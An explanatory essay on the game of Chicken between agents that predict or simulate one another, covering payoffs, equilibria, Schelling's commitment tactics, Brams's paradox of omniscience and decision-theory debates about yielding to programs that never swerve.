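# The game of Chicken between agents that model each other's decision procedures

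## What is the game of Chicken, and what does it mean to model an opponent?

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, and both do worst when neither gives way. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. The first to swerve is the "chicken", or coward, and if neither swerves, they crash. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, reduces the contest to a single choice for each driver, who must swerve or go straight without seeing what the other picks.

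The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared Chicken to nuclear brinkmanship, in which governments press a dispute towards war and count on the other side to back down. He thought they might get away with it a few times, until loss of face came to seem worse than annihilation. Herman Kahn, a strategist formerly at the RAND Corporation, defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". A 1965 review of his *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books printed his warning that governments may discover only after peace has failed that they cannot both stand firm on incompatible positions.

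The formal game leaves out the gradual rise in risk over the days of a real crisis, but it keeps one awkward feature of the original. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out that nobody can decline to play Chicken against an insistent opponent, because refusing amounts to swerving.

### The payoffs

A player's payoff is T for going straight against a driver who swerves, R when both swerve, S for swerving against a driver who goes straight, and P in a crash. Any game with T > R > S > P is a game of Chicken. The worked examples use T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10. In each cell below, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

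| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The letters come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they stand for temptation, reward, sucker and punishment. Two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the order of payoffs as T > R > P > S. Chicken swaps the last two, which reverses the best reply to an aggressive opponent. A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other player does. A prisoner whose partner confesses should confess too, since P is better than S, but a driver whose opponent goes straight should swerve, since −1 is better than −10.

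Because of the swap, Chicken has no move that is always best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a prisoner can choose it knowing only his own payoffs. In Chicken, going straight is best if the other driver swerves and disastrous if the other driver also goes straight, so each driver needs some idea of what the other will do.

### Three equilibria

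A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Chicken has two "pure" equilibria, meaning ones in which neither player randomises. If Row goes straight and Column swerves, Row gets 1 and would get 0 by swerving, while Column gets −1 and would get −10 by going straight. This is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the same outcome with the roles reversed. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by going straight. Both going straight is not one either, because either driver could raise their payoff from −10 to −1 by swerving.

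There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver randomises. Let p be the probability that the opponent goes straight. Then a driver can expect:

- from going straight, (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p
- from swerving, (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−1) = −p

A driver will randomise between two moves only if they have the same expected payoff. Going straight (1 − 11p) and swerving (−p) have the same expected payoff when p = 1/10, and that payoff is −0.1. If each driver independently goes straight one time in ten, then in a hundred meetings, on average, both swerve in 81, exactly one swerves in 18, and they crash in one.

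With general payoffs, each driver in the mixed equilibrium goes straight with probability (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)). The pure equilibria depend only on how the outcomes are ranked, and *Elements of Game Theory* finds the same two using only the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1. The mixed equilibrium also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If those ranks were the actual payoffs, each driver would go straight half the time. If the crash payoff were −1,000 instead of −10, each would go straight only one time in a thousand and, oddly, both drivers' average payoff would rise, to −0.001.

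Each of the two pure equilibria favours one driver, and the rules give no reason to expect one over the other. The mixed equilibrium treats the drivers alike but gives each a lower average payoff than the 0 they would get by both swerving. An outside signal can help, such as a traffic light that shows green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. Each driver then gets an average payoff of 0, and neither gains by disobeying the light while the other obeys. But the light works by breaking the symmetry between the drivers, and two drivers alone on a road may have no way to do that.

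John Maynard Smith and George Price brought Chicken into the study of animal conflict, where it became known as the Hawk-Dove game. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) lists Chicken, Snowdrift and Hawk-Dove as names for one game. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two doves get V/2 each. When two hawks fight, the winner takes the resource and the loser suffers harm C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. If C is greater than V, the game is Chicken, and in the mixed equilibrium each animal plays hawk with probability V/C. If C is less than V, playing hawk is better even against a hawk, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

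In a population whose members cannot tell their roles apart, the mixed strategy is the only evolutionarily stable one: no rare alternative can spread once everyone has adopted it. If the animals can tell owner from intruder, the pure equilibria become stable instead. Usually the owner fights and the intruder leaves. The reverse rule is equally stable in theory, and in one species of spider the occupant leaves when an invader appears.

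### Winning by giving up a choice

If the logic of the game does not determine who wins, tactics may. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver's choice depends on a guess about the other's, which depends on a guess about the first driver's, and so on without end: "I must concede because he won't. He won't because he thinks I will." Schelling's solution was for one party to visibly and irreversibly give up its freedom to concede.

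His main example is the sale of a house. A buyer values it at $20,000, the seller knows this, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer only says that he will pay no more, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, for a house worth $20,000 to him. His claim that he will pay no more is now true, and the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

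In Chicken the equivalent is to rip out the steering wheel and throw it from the window where the other driver can see it. The other driver must now choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, and so swerves. The driver without a wheel gets 1, and has benefited from giving up an option. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling used a phrase from accident law to describe this advantage, which often goes to whoever leaves the other side the "last clear chance" to avert the collision. He explained in the same way how protesters can stop a train by lying on the tracks, since their threat is credible once only the engine driver can prevent the bloodshed.

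Schelling's first condition is that the other side must see the commitment. Against an opponent who has not seen it and goes straight one time in ten, the driver without a wheel expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, the same as her expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium. The commitment must also be hard to undo, since the seller of the house might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. Finally, it must come before the other side's commitment. Schelling imagined bargainers who commit themselves by letter, each signing before the other's letter arrives, so that both are bound to incompatible positions. In Chicken, that means two cars without steering wheels and a payoff of −10 each. *Elements of Game Theory* claims that a player with a convincing commitment to hold course always beats a rational opponent, but this is true only if the opponent can still turn.

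### Kinds of opponent

For her commitment to count, Schelling's driver has to do something that the other driver sees in time. But if the other driver can find out how she makes decisions, she may not need to touch the steering wheel. Being someone who would never swerve could be enough, and this possibility makes the rest of the subject difficult.

A *decision procedure* is the rule or program that determines a player's move from what she knows, including what she knows about her opponent. A *policy* is the resulting full plan, which specifies a move for each possible opponent or observation. Two procedures can share no code and still produce the same policy.

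*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) defines a policy for players who can predict each other's moves. The policy has three parts: the probability that the player acts on a prediction, the moves she plays when she does not, and a table giving the probability of each reply to each predicted move. For Chicken, the table has two columns, one for a predicted "swerve" and one for a predicted "straight".

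A *fixed bot* is a program whose move does not depend on the opponent. In Hutter's terms, it either never consults a prediction or has two identical columns that match what it would have done without one. The *never-swerver* is the fixed bot that always goes straight. A *responder* predicts the opponent's move and makes the best reply. Its columns are opposites, because it goes straight against a predicted swerve and swerves against a predicted "straight". A responder that is unsure of its prediction should, by the sums above, swerve whenever the chance of meeting "straight" is above one in ten. It should swerve even against an opponent who swerves four times out of five, since going straight would bring −1.2 on average and swerving −0.2.

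*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of tests for artificial agents that learn alongside one another, contains a game of Chicken close to this pairing. Some of its background players were trained to commit strongly to hawk and others to dove, and in one test the partner can be either kind. To score well, the agent being tested has to find out which kind it faces and then play the opposite strategy.

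A *copy* is an opponent that runs the same decision procedure as the agent on the same information, so it makes the same choice. That choice can be either move. Two never-swervers are copies of each other, and so are two responders built alike. Hutter traces a related idea to Douglas Hofstadter, who coined "superrationality" in 1983 to describe players who expect others who reason the same way to reach the same decision.

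### Ways of finding out

A driver can learn about her opponent's procedure by several routes, and they give different sorts of knowledge.

Ordinary prediction relies on observed behaviour. Someone who has seen a rival hold course in nineteen of twenty earlier meetings expects him to do it again, without knowing why he does it. Philosophers have studied an idealised forecaster of this kind in Newcomb's problem, in which a being foresees a person's choice and arranges her rewards accordingly. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that in that literature, the forecaster's own behaviour is fixed in advance. In Chicken, a forecaster is also a player, with its own payoffs and choices.

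A driver simulates an opponent by running his decision procedure to see what move it produces. If the opponent is a program, the driver can start a second copy and give it the description of the meeting. This resembles seeing a commitment, but *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* describes a difference. In the standard model of commitment, one player binds herself and the other always sees it. In simulation, the observer chooses whether to give up some payoff to look, and the observed player does not know whether anyone is looking. If both players try to simulate each other, each simulation would have to contain the other, in an infinite regress.

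A player can predict an opponent's move by reading its code without running it. If the program is the single instruction "go straight", the move is obvious. A player can also compare the opponent's code with her own, character by character, to find out whether it is a copy. In program games, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before moving.

Proofs can establish what a program will do even when its code is too complicated to understand at a glance. Suppose a program does a very long calculation on whole numbers, squares the result, and swerves only if the square is negative. Running it might take years, but a short proof shows that it never swerves, because no whole number has a negative square. Hutter describes agents, devised by Andrew Critch, that search every proof up to a certain length for one that shows what the opponent will do.

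Any of these routes may lead a driver to predict that her opponent will go straight, and the best reply to that is to swerve and take −1. But the prediction can be true for different reasons. The opponent may be a fixed bot that goes straight whatever she does. It may be a copy of her, which goes straight only if she does, so she would make the prediction false by swerving. Or it may be a responder that examined her procedure, found that she yields to anyone who holds course, and went straight for that reason; it would have swerved for a driver who does not yield. She therefore needs to know what the opponent would have done had she been a different kind of driver, which the prediction leaves out.

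## Why can a player who never swerves beat one who predicts it?

In Chicken, a driver who can foresee his opponent's move may do worse than one who cannot. The political scientist Steven Brams named this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), a chapter of *Superior Beings* (second edition, 2007). The book uses game theory to examine whether people could recognise a being with God's powers from the way it played, but the paradox applies to any reliable predictor, including a program that reads its opponent's code.

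### The paradox step by step

Suppose that a predictor (he) meets another driver (she). He foresees her move without error and makes the best reply to it. She knows this about him, although he does not tell her what he has foreseen. With the main payoffs, the reasoning runs:

1. If she swerves, he will have foreseen it and will go straight. She will get −1 and he will get 1.
2. If she goes straight, he will have foreseen it and will swerve, because −1 is better for him than −10. She will get 1.
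3. She prefers 1 to −1, so she goes straight.
4. He foresees this and swerves, for a payoff of −1.

The predictor has made no mistake at any point, since −1 is the most he can get against a driver who goes straight. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post, goes through the same steps with "cooperate" for swerving and "defect" for going straight. One reader replied that the game was really Chicken, because a player who is certain the other will defect does best to cooperate.

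The predictor's foresight hurts him only when the other player knows about it and knows that he will act on it. If she knew that he would go straight whatever he foresaw, she would swerve. Suppose instead that she has no idea he can predict her, and goes straight one time in ten, as in the mixed equilibrium. He gets 1 in the nine meetings out of ten where she swerves and −1 in the other, for an average of 0.8, compared with −0.1 without foresight. Brams likewise requires both that the being is omniscient and that the other player knows it. In many of the games in *Superior Beings*, a person cannot tell from the play whether she faces a superior being, and a predictor in Chicken would benefit from that doubt.

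Brams (1982) points out in *Belief in God* that making one player omniscient is equivalent to having the other player move first. In Chicken, a driver who moves first goes straight and leaves the other with what Schelling called the last clear chance to avoid the crash. A perfect predictor always has that last clear chance, even if he swerves a minute before the other driver decides, because only he acts with knowledge of the other's move.

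Acting second in this sense sometimes helps. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect predictor wins every round. *Belief in God* describes a game in which God chooses whether to reveal himself and a person chooses whether to believe. Brams assumes that God would rather stay hidden whatever the person does, so God gains nothing by foreseeing the person's choice. But if the person could foresee God's choice, and God knew it, God would reveal himself, the person would believe, and both would be better off. There are 78 distinct games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams finds that omniscience hurts the player who has it in six of them, including Chicken. He also reports Vladimir Lefebvre's suggestion that the loss simply comes with knowing the future.

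The player who never swerves cannot win by bluffing, because her opponent predicts her actual move, whatever she threatens. She also doesn't need to throw away her steering wheel, as Schelling's driver did, because going straight is already her best reply to a swerve.

### How accurate must the predictor be?

Real predictors make mistakes. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, analyse a predictor who is right with probability p, whichever move the other player makes. She knows p, and she knows that he will act on his forecast, but she does not know what the forecast is. Applied to Chicken, their method gives her an expected payoff of:

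- from going straight, p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10
- from swerving, p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p

Suppose the predictor forecasts the other player's move correctly with probability p. If she goes straight, he swerves when his forecast is right (she gets 1) and they crash when it is wrong (she gets −10), so her expected payoff is 11p − 10. If she swerves, he goes straight when his forecast is right (she gets −1) and they both swerve when it is wrong (she gets 0), so her expected payoff is −p. Going straight is better for her when 11p − 10 is greater than −p, which means p is greater than 5/6.

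For any payoffs, she should go straight if the probability that he predicts her correctly is above (R − P) / ((R − P) + (T − S)). R − P is what she saves by swerving if his forecast is wrong, and T − S is what she gains by going straight if it is right. The worse the crash, the more accurate he must be for going straight to be her better choice. With a crash payoff of −1,000, she should go straight only if he is right more than 99.8% of the time. If the payoffs were the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, any accuracy above 50% would be enough.

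| Predictor's accuracy | Her payoff from going straight | Her payoff from swerving | Her better move | Predictor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −3.4 | −0.6 | Swerve | 0.6 |
| 80% | −1.2 | −0.8 | Swerve | 0.8 |
| 90% | −0.1 | −0.9 | Go straight | −1.9 |
| 95% | 0.45 | −0.95 | Go straight | −1.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | Go straight | −1 |

The predictor gains from being more accurate until he is right five times in six. Just past that threshold, his average payoff falls from about 0.83 to −2.5, because she stops swerving and his remaining errors cause crashes. A predictor who improves from 80% to 90% is therefore better off if she doesn't know it. Her own average payoff falls as his accuracy rises to the threshold, where either move brings her −0.83, and rises after that. It exceeds the −0.1 of the mixed equilibrium only if he is right more than nine times in ten.

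The 5/6 figure assumes that the predictor always acts on his forecasts, but a careful predictor might not. Suppose he initially thinks she is equally likely to swerve or go straight, and his forecasts are right five times in six. When he forecasts a swerve, there is still a one-in-six chance that she will go straight. A driver should swerve whenever that chance is above one in ten, so he should swerve whatever he forecasts. She then gets 1 by going straight, even though he is not accurate enough to make that worthwhile in Brams and Kilgour's model. Crashes happen in that model because the predictor follows his forecast even when the payoffs favor swerving.

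The calculation also treats her choice as evidence of what he has forecast. Someone might object that he made his forecast yesterday and nothing she does now can change it. If she thinks he has forecast a swerve and will go straight, her best move is to swerve. If she thinks he has forecast "straight" and will swerve, her best move is to go straight. His forecast comes true in both cases, so on this view perfect prediction is compatible with either result, and the paradox disappears unless she has some other reason to expect him to swerve. Brams and Kilgour deal with the issue by assuming that she compares her expected payoffs given each choice. For perfect prediction in games with several pure equilibria, they have her compare her payoffs in the equilibrium that goes with each of her moves and choose the move with the highest payoff. In Chicken, she therefore goes straight for a payoff of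 1 instead of swerving for −1.

The assumption is easier to accept in Chicken than in some of their other games, because neither swerving nor driving straight is better in every case. They model the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme as a game in which Iran does better by developing weapons whatever Israel does. If Israel's forecasts are accurate enough, Iran should still refrain, giving up the move that is better in every case, as in Newcomb's problem.

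### When prediction helps both sides

Brams and Kilgour's main result is much more favourable to predictors. They identify eight games in which accurate forecasting leads both players to an outcome that each ranks first or second, even though it is not a Nash equilibrium. In those games, the predictor's best reply to a cooperative move is to cooperate, but in Chicken, which is not among the eight, his best reply to a swerve is to go straight. The more accurate he is, the less reason the other player has to swerve.

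The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many analysts have treated as Chicken, shows how much the outcome depends on the predictor's preferences. The Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles from Cuba or keep them there, and the United States could blockade the island or bomb the missile sites. If the game was Chicken and the United States was a good predictor, the paradox implies that the Soviet Union should have won by keeping its missiles. Instead, it withdrew them. Brams and Kilgour argue that the American government did not have Chicken's preferences, and they quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser: "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them." A predictor who would rather fight than give way has no reason to yield to an opponent he expects to stand firm. Soviet leaders who expected an attack if they kept the missiles would then have had good reason to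 withdraw them.

Brams and Kilgour's account of American preferences is plausible, but the case is weak evidence that accurate prediction settled the crisis. They themselves note that President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, and that Cuba held four times as many Soviet troops as American intelligence had estimated.

### What changes if the players can move again

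Brams answered the paradox by changing the rules. He sketched what became the *theory of moves* in *Superior Beings* and set it out fully in a 1994 book. Macmillan Learning's *Theory of Moves*, a textbook chapter, lists the rules. Play starts in one of the four cells of the payoff table. Either player may switch to their other move, the opponent may respond by switching, and they take turns until someone declines or play returns to the starting cell. The players receive only the payoffs in the cell where play ends. Before moving, each player works backwards from the end to see where a move would lead.

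Suppose play starts where the paradox left it, with her going straight for 1 and the predictor swerving for −1. He switches to going straight, which puts both of them in the crash cell, and it is her turn. She can stay there for −10 or swerve for −1, so she swerves. He has now reached 1 by passing through the crash, so he stops. If she can act before he does, she should therefore swerve at once and settle for 0.

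Once both players are swerving, neither has a reason to move if they are far-sighted. If one went straight, the other could go straight too, and the first would then have to swerve and end with −1 instead of 0. Brams calls an outcome a *nonmyopic equilibrium* if far-sighted players would stay at it or move to it. Mutual swerving is a nonmyopic equilibrium in Chicken, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

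The theory does not always lead to compromise. According to Macmillan Learning, either driver's victory can also be a nonmyopic equilibrium, depending on where play starts and who has "order power", the ability to decide who moves first. If play starts in the crash cell, each driver wants the other to back out first, as in the original game, and whoever has order power wins.

One difficulty with using the theory to defend the predictor is that the theory treats a crash as harmless as long as a player then moves out of it. That may be reasonable for a diplomatic crisis in which armies confront each other and then withdraw, but not for two cars. The textbook makes the same reservation about nuclear war, after which there may be nobody left to make the next move.

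The predictor's manoeuvre also requires the other driver to be willing to reconsider. It works on a driver who went straight because she calculated that he would yield, since she can calculate again when he stops yielding. It fails against a program that never swerves. When the program's turn comes in the crash cell, it goes straight, and he gets −10. If he foresees this, he will keep yielding and accept −1.

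Brams acknowledged that a second paradox affects six games, in which further moves may not help the omniscient player. Jordan (2023) goes further in *Game theory and omniscience*, arguing that the original paradox has no resolution in what he calls normal games. He is right about a game in which each driver chooses once, because the theory of moves describes what would happen in a longer game.

### Can the predictor avoid the loss?

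An earlier theory helps to show what the predictor is doing wrong, if he is doing anything wrong. Nigel Howard's *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) studied "metagames". A metagame is the game that would exist if one player chose after the other, knowing the other's choice. That player picks a rule for replying, and in Chicken he has four:

- always swerve
- always go straight
- do the same as the other driver
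- do the opposite

Brams's predictor does the opposite of what he predicts the other driver will do. If she knows his rule and chooses the move that is best for her, she goes straight and he swerves, so he gets −1, the same as if he always swerved. If he copied her move instead, she would get 0 for swerving and −10 for going straight, so both would swerve and he would get 0. If he always went straight, she would swerve and he would get 1.

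Both of the better rules require him to crash deliberately when he foresees that she will go straight, and Chicken's payoffs give him no reason to do so at that point. It is harder to say whether he could refuse to yield as a matter of policy. Brams also credits Howard with analysing a paradox of "inducement", in which one player has a move that is always best for her, so her opponent can anticipate it and do better than she does. In Chicken, however, the driver whose move is easy to anticipate wins.

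If he declines to play by leaving the road to her, that is the same as swerving. If he has a real exit, such as staying at home for a payoff of 0, he should take it, because he expects −1 from the meeting. But Chicken has no such option, so he would be playing a larger game in which he first chooses whether to enter Chicken.

The predictor might instead refuse to look at his forecast of the other player's move. If she can see that he has not looked and cannot look, they are back in ordinary Chicken, with its three equilibria and no advantage to either side. But he always has a reason to look in secret, because once she has settled on a move, knowing it can only help him choose his reply. She can work this out too. Unless he visibly destroys his means of predicting her, she has reason to suspect that he will look, and so to go straight.

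Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* retells the paradox as a race between a space traveller and an omniscient alien called Zentarr, and notes that Zentarr is not immortal. This matters because if he could survive the crash unharmed, and preferred it to losing, he would go straight against an opponent who went straight. His payoffs would no longer be those of Chicken, and the traveller would lose by holding course.

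Lastly, he could bind himself first by throwing his steering wheel out of the window before she decides. The crash is still the worst result for both, but now only she can turn. Before he throws the wheel, his forecasts can still be useful if they cover how she would react to seeing it go. He should throw it away if she would then swerve, but if she never swerves, throwing it away would bring him −10, so he should keep it and swerve.

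## Should an agent swerve for a program that never will, and does it matter who wrote it?

One reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* observed that a rock resting on the accelerator would defeat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. The rock is the simplest player that never swerves. Its car goes straight whatever the other driver does or is disposed to do, so she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight.

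She should therefore swerve. The main theories of rational choice agree on this, although they define the best move differently:

- *Causal decision theory* tells her to choose the move that would cause the best results.
- *Evidential decision theory* tells her to choose the move with the highest expected payoff given that she makes it, so that her own choice counts as evidence about everything else.
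- *Functional decision theory* tells her to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs, including inside an opponent's prediction of her.
- *Updateless decision theory*, or UDT, tells her to make the move prescribed by the policy that looked best before she observed anything.

Her choice has no effect on the rock and is no evidence about what it will do. The rock does not run or predict her decision procedure. Under all four theories, she therefore compares −1 for swerving with −10 for going straight, unless another opponent decides how to treat her by checking how she treats rocks.

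### Stupidity, or nothing to lose?

The reader who brought up the rock meant it to show that stupidity can be an advantage. Another replied that the rock wins because "it has nothing to lose". The first answered that the rock would behave the same way if it had Chicken's preferences but no ability to act on them. Another objection was that a rock cannot win anything, because winning implies preferences, and that otherwise gravity would win whenever someone decided not to jump off a tall building. But one participant noted that the example does not depend on a rock, since a human driver with slow reactions or bad judgement could have the same advantage.

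A driver has the advantage in Chicken when her move does not respond to the other driver and the other driver knows this. Schelling's driver without a steering wheel wins for this reason, though she is not stupid and has as much to lose as anyone. Stupidity or indifference would not secure the same advantage, because a stupid driver might panic and swerve, and a driver who did not care whether he lived might swerve on a whim.

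An opponent with nothing to lose cannot be deterred. A crash does not punish a rock on a car's pedal, and a driver who refuses to yield to such cars will not meet fewer of them. The same is true if the person who put the rock there is safe at home and does not mind losing the car. But if he would suffer the −10 from a crash himself, he has to consider, before placing the rock, whether the other driver will yield.

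### A never-swerver made by prediction

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a game in which a player benefits from this kind of foresight. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human. The human cannot simulate the agent but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, losing in the same way as Brams's predictor.

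Once the human has written 9, the agent is in the same position as if it faced a rock with a 9 painted on it. But she wrote 9 only because she expected the agent to write 1. If she had expected it to write 5 whatever she did, she would have done best to write 5, because 9 would have earned her nothing.

The equivalent in Chicken is an engineer who reads the other driver's decision procedure before they meet. If he finds that she yields to programs that never swerve, he installs one in his car. It consists of the single instruction "go straight" and doesn't respond to anything she does. If he finds that she does not yield, he expects −10 from installing it and leaves it out. Suppose both drivers swerve in that case, for 0 each. A policy of yielding then gets her −1 against him, while a policy of refusing gets her 0 without a crash, because he never installs the program.

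This requires the engineer to predict her policy accurately. Suppose he gets it wrong with probability e, whichever policy she has. Yielding then gives her −(1 − e) on average, because he sometimes leaves the bot out by mistake. Refusing gives her −10e, because he sometimes installs it by mistake and they crash. Refusing is better only if e is less than 1/11, which means he must be right more than about 91% of the time.

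Under causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein describe elsewhere as the modern academic standard, she should swerve for the engineer's bot just as she would for a rock, because nothing she does on the road can change whether he put it there. She should also swerve under evidential decision theory once she has seen the bot, since she is then certain that it is there. *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post, calls agents of this general kind "cowards" because they respond to whatever incentives they face, regardless of whether someone created those incentives to exploit them.

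Even these agents may refuse if they expect to play again. The post's example is a child who won't hand over her lunch money if doing so would invite more bullying. In Chicken, a driver's payoff is 9 lower if she crashes than if she swerves, and 1 higher for each later bot that the crash deters. A causal reasoner would crash once if doing so would deter ten future bots. The argument for refusing the engineer is more controversial because it applies even if the agent and the engineer meet only once and nobody else hears of it.

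### Is the opponent's move already settled?

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, an essay on the limits of updateless decision theory (UDT), claims that a UDT agent could refuse to swerve in such a case. Its readers argued in 2019 about whether the agent would. According to the essay, if the other players can see the agent's policy and choose their best reply to it, the agent can adopt a policy of ignoring bullies, and they will then gain nothing by bullying it. The agent decides "before" they do in the sense that their reasoning takes its policy as given, regardless of who acts first.

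One reader wrote that UDT swerves for a madman, but that a smart opponent who becomes a madman to exploit UDT is a different case, because UDT's decision then influences the opponent's earlier reasoning as well as the outcome of the game. The reader argued that UDT can "retroactively erase the situation" by crashing into the "formerly smart madman".

The argument does not require the crash to change the past. The opponent made his prediction by working out what the agent's procedure does when it meets a never-swerver, and the procedure gives the same answer on the road as it did in his prediction. If that answer is "go straight" and he predicted accurately, he already knew the agent would not swerve and had no reason to become a never-swerver.

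Another reader replied that the agent would need *logical updatelessness*, which UDT lacks and nobody knows how to achieve in general. The first reader then proposed a precise version of the agent that chooses its move by searching for proofs about the payoffs. The critic asked how a human should play against such an agent if it had enough computing power to simulate her. The critic would go straight, expecting the agent to predict this and swerve.

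The agent's defender accepted that it would swerve, but attributed this to a technicality. The human assumes that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. An agent that reasons from those axioms cannot prove this, so in one respect the human can predict the agent better than it can predict itself. This explanation may be correct, but it is a weak defence, because almost everyone makes that assumption and so almost any opponent could exploit the agent.

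The two readers disagreed about what an agent should treat as fixed when it decides. A driver learns some facts by looking, such as which car is coming towards her. She learns *logical facts*, which follow from definitions and axioms, by thinking. The trillionth digit of pi is a logical fact, and so is a given program's output on a given input. Under UDT, she should choose her policy as if she had not yet made her observations. It is much less clear how UDT applies to facts she has worked out.

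Suppose she knows the engineer's decision procedure as well as her own. She might then be able to prove, before seeing his car, that he will install a bot that never swerves. If she treats this as settled, she faces the same choice as she would with a rock, and she swerves. The engineer followed the same reasoning when he examined her procedure, which is why he installed the bot.

A logically updateless driver would ask which reply to such a proof is best, given that the engineer will find out her reply, rather than treat the proof as settling the matter. She would choose to go straight. The proof would then fail, because one of its steps was that she yields. The two consistent outcomes are that he installs the bot and she yields, or that she would refuse to yield and he leaves it out.

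To compare these outcomes, the driver has to ask what the engineer would have done if her own procedure had produced a different move. But her procedure is a fixed program. If it outputs "swerve", supposing that it outputs "go straight" is like supposing that 7 is even, and it is unclear what would follow. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions *counterpossibles*. They discuss two attempts at a decision theory that handles them, one using graphical models and the other using proof search.

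Another difficulty is deciding when to stop thinking. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* notes that "thinking longer is a kind of updating", so a driver who wants to avoid updating on logical facts must choose her policy early, while she is still badly informed. According to the essay, the best existing theory of logical uncertainty guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs formed after only a little thought. If a driver chose to refuse to swerve after one second of thought, the engineer could not exploit her, but she might have badly underestimated how many rocks are on the road.

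The essay concludes that ignoring observations when choosing a policy still seems worthwhile, but ignoring logical facts does not seem to make sense. It is uncomfortable, however, to treat the two so differently.

### When the driver cannot tell a rock from a made bot

In practice, the driver may not know whether she is facing a rock or the engineer's bot. Reading the code does not help, because both programs contain only the instruction "go straight", and what matters is why someone put the program there. INFORMS (2011), in a column comparing Chicken between cars with a political fight over a budget, warned that a player can never fully rule out that the opponent "really is insane" rather than playing well.

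Suppose a share r of the opponents she might meet are rocks. Another share m are like the engineer, who reads her policy correctly, commits to going straight only if she yields, and otherwise swerves along with her. The rest behave the same way whichever policy she chooses, so we can leave them out.

| Her policy | Payoff against a rock | Payoff against an opponent who commits only if she yields | Contribution to her average payoff |
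|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield to never-swervers | −1 | −1 | −(r + m) |
| Always refuse | −10 | 0 | −10r |
| Yield only to rocks, if she can tell | −1 | 0 | −r |

Refusing is better than yielding when 10r < r + m, that is, when m > 9r. By refusing, she loses 9 more each time she meets a rock and saves 1 each time her refusal stops an opponent from committing.

If 2% of opponents are rocks and 10% would commit only if she yields, then she loses an average of 0.12 per meeting by yielding and 0.20 by refusing. She should yield, even though five in six of the never-swervers she meets will be exploiting her. The two losses are equal when the second group reaches 18% of opponents, and at 30% she loses 0.32 by yielding and still only 0.20 by refusing.

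With general payoffs, refusing is better when m(R − S) is greater than r(S − P). A worse crash makes refusing harder to justify. If the crash payoff were −1,000, m would have to be more than 999 times r.

Opponents' mistakes also raise the threshold. If they misread her with probability e, refusing is worthwhile only when m(1 − 11e) is greater than 9r. Opponents who are right 95% of the time would have to outnumber rocks by more than 20 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for perfect predictors.

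The calculation also shows why refusing to swerve is hard to carry out. If opponents read a driver perfectly and she always refuses, none of them will install a bot, because they see that it would be pointless. Every never-swerver she meets is therefore a rock. Each time, swerving would save her 9, and crashing deters nobody in that meeting. But if she swerves for this reason, her opponents will have foreseen it and installed bots.

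*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* describes updatelessness as the willingness to accept a loss in the actual world for a hypothetical benefit elsewhere. The driver who refuses to swerve takes this loss whenever she crashes into a rock. If she meets many opponents, she also gets the benefit in the meetings where nobody has installed a bot. If she plays only once, against a rock, the benefit exists only in a situation that did not happen. The post argues that people should build agents that update, at least until the agents are smarter and know more than people do.

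A driver who could tell rocks from made bots would do better than one who followed either fixed policy. In the example with 30%, she would lose only 0.02 per meeting. But the engineer would then have a reason to make his bot look like an accident, by damaging the steering or claiming the car came that way from the factory. To see through this, she would need to know the bot's history, including whether its maker had studied her. Without that knowledge, she still has other options, such as refusing only some of the time.

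### Which opponents count as rocks?

A program can count as a rock even if someone wrote it. Suppose an engineer installs a program that never swerves because most drivers yield, and he knows nothing about the driver he will meet. Her policy cannot have influenced his decision, since he never examined it. She should therefore count him in r, even if his reasons were selfish.

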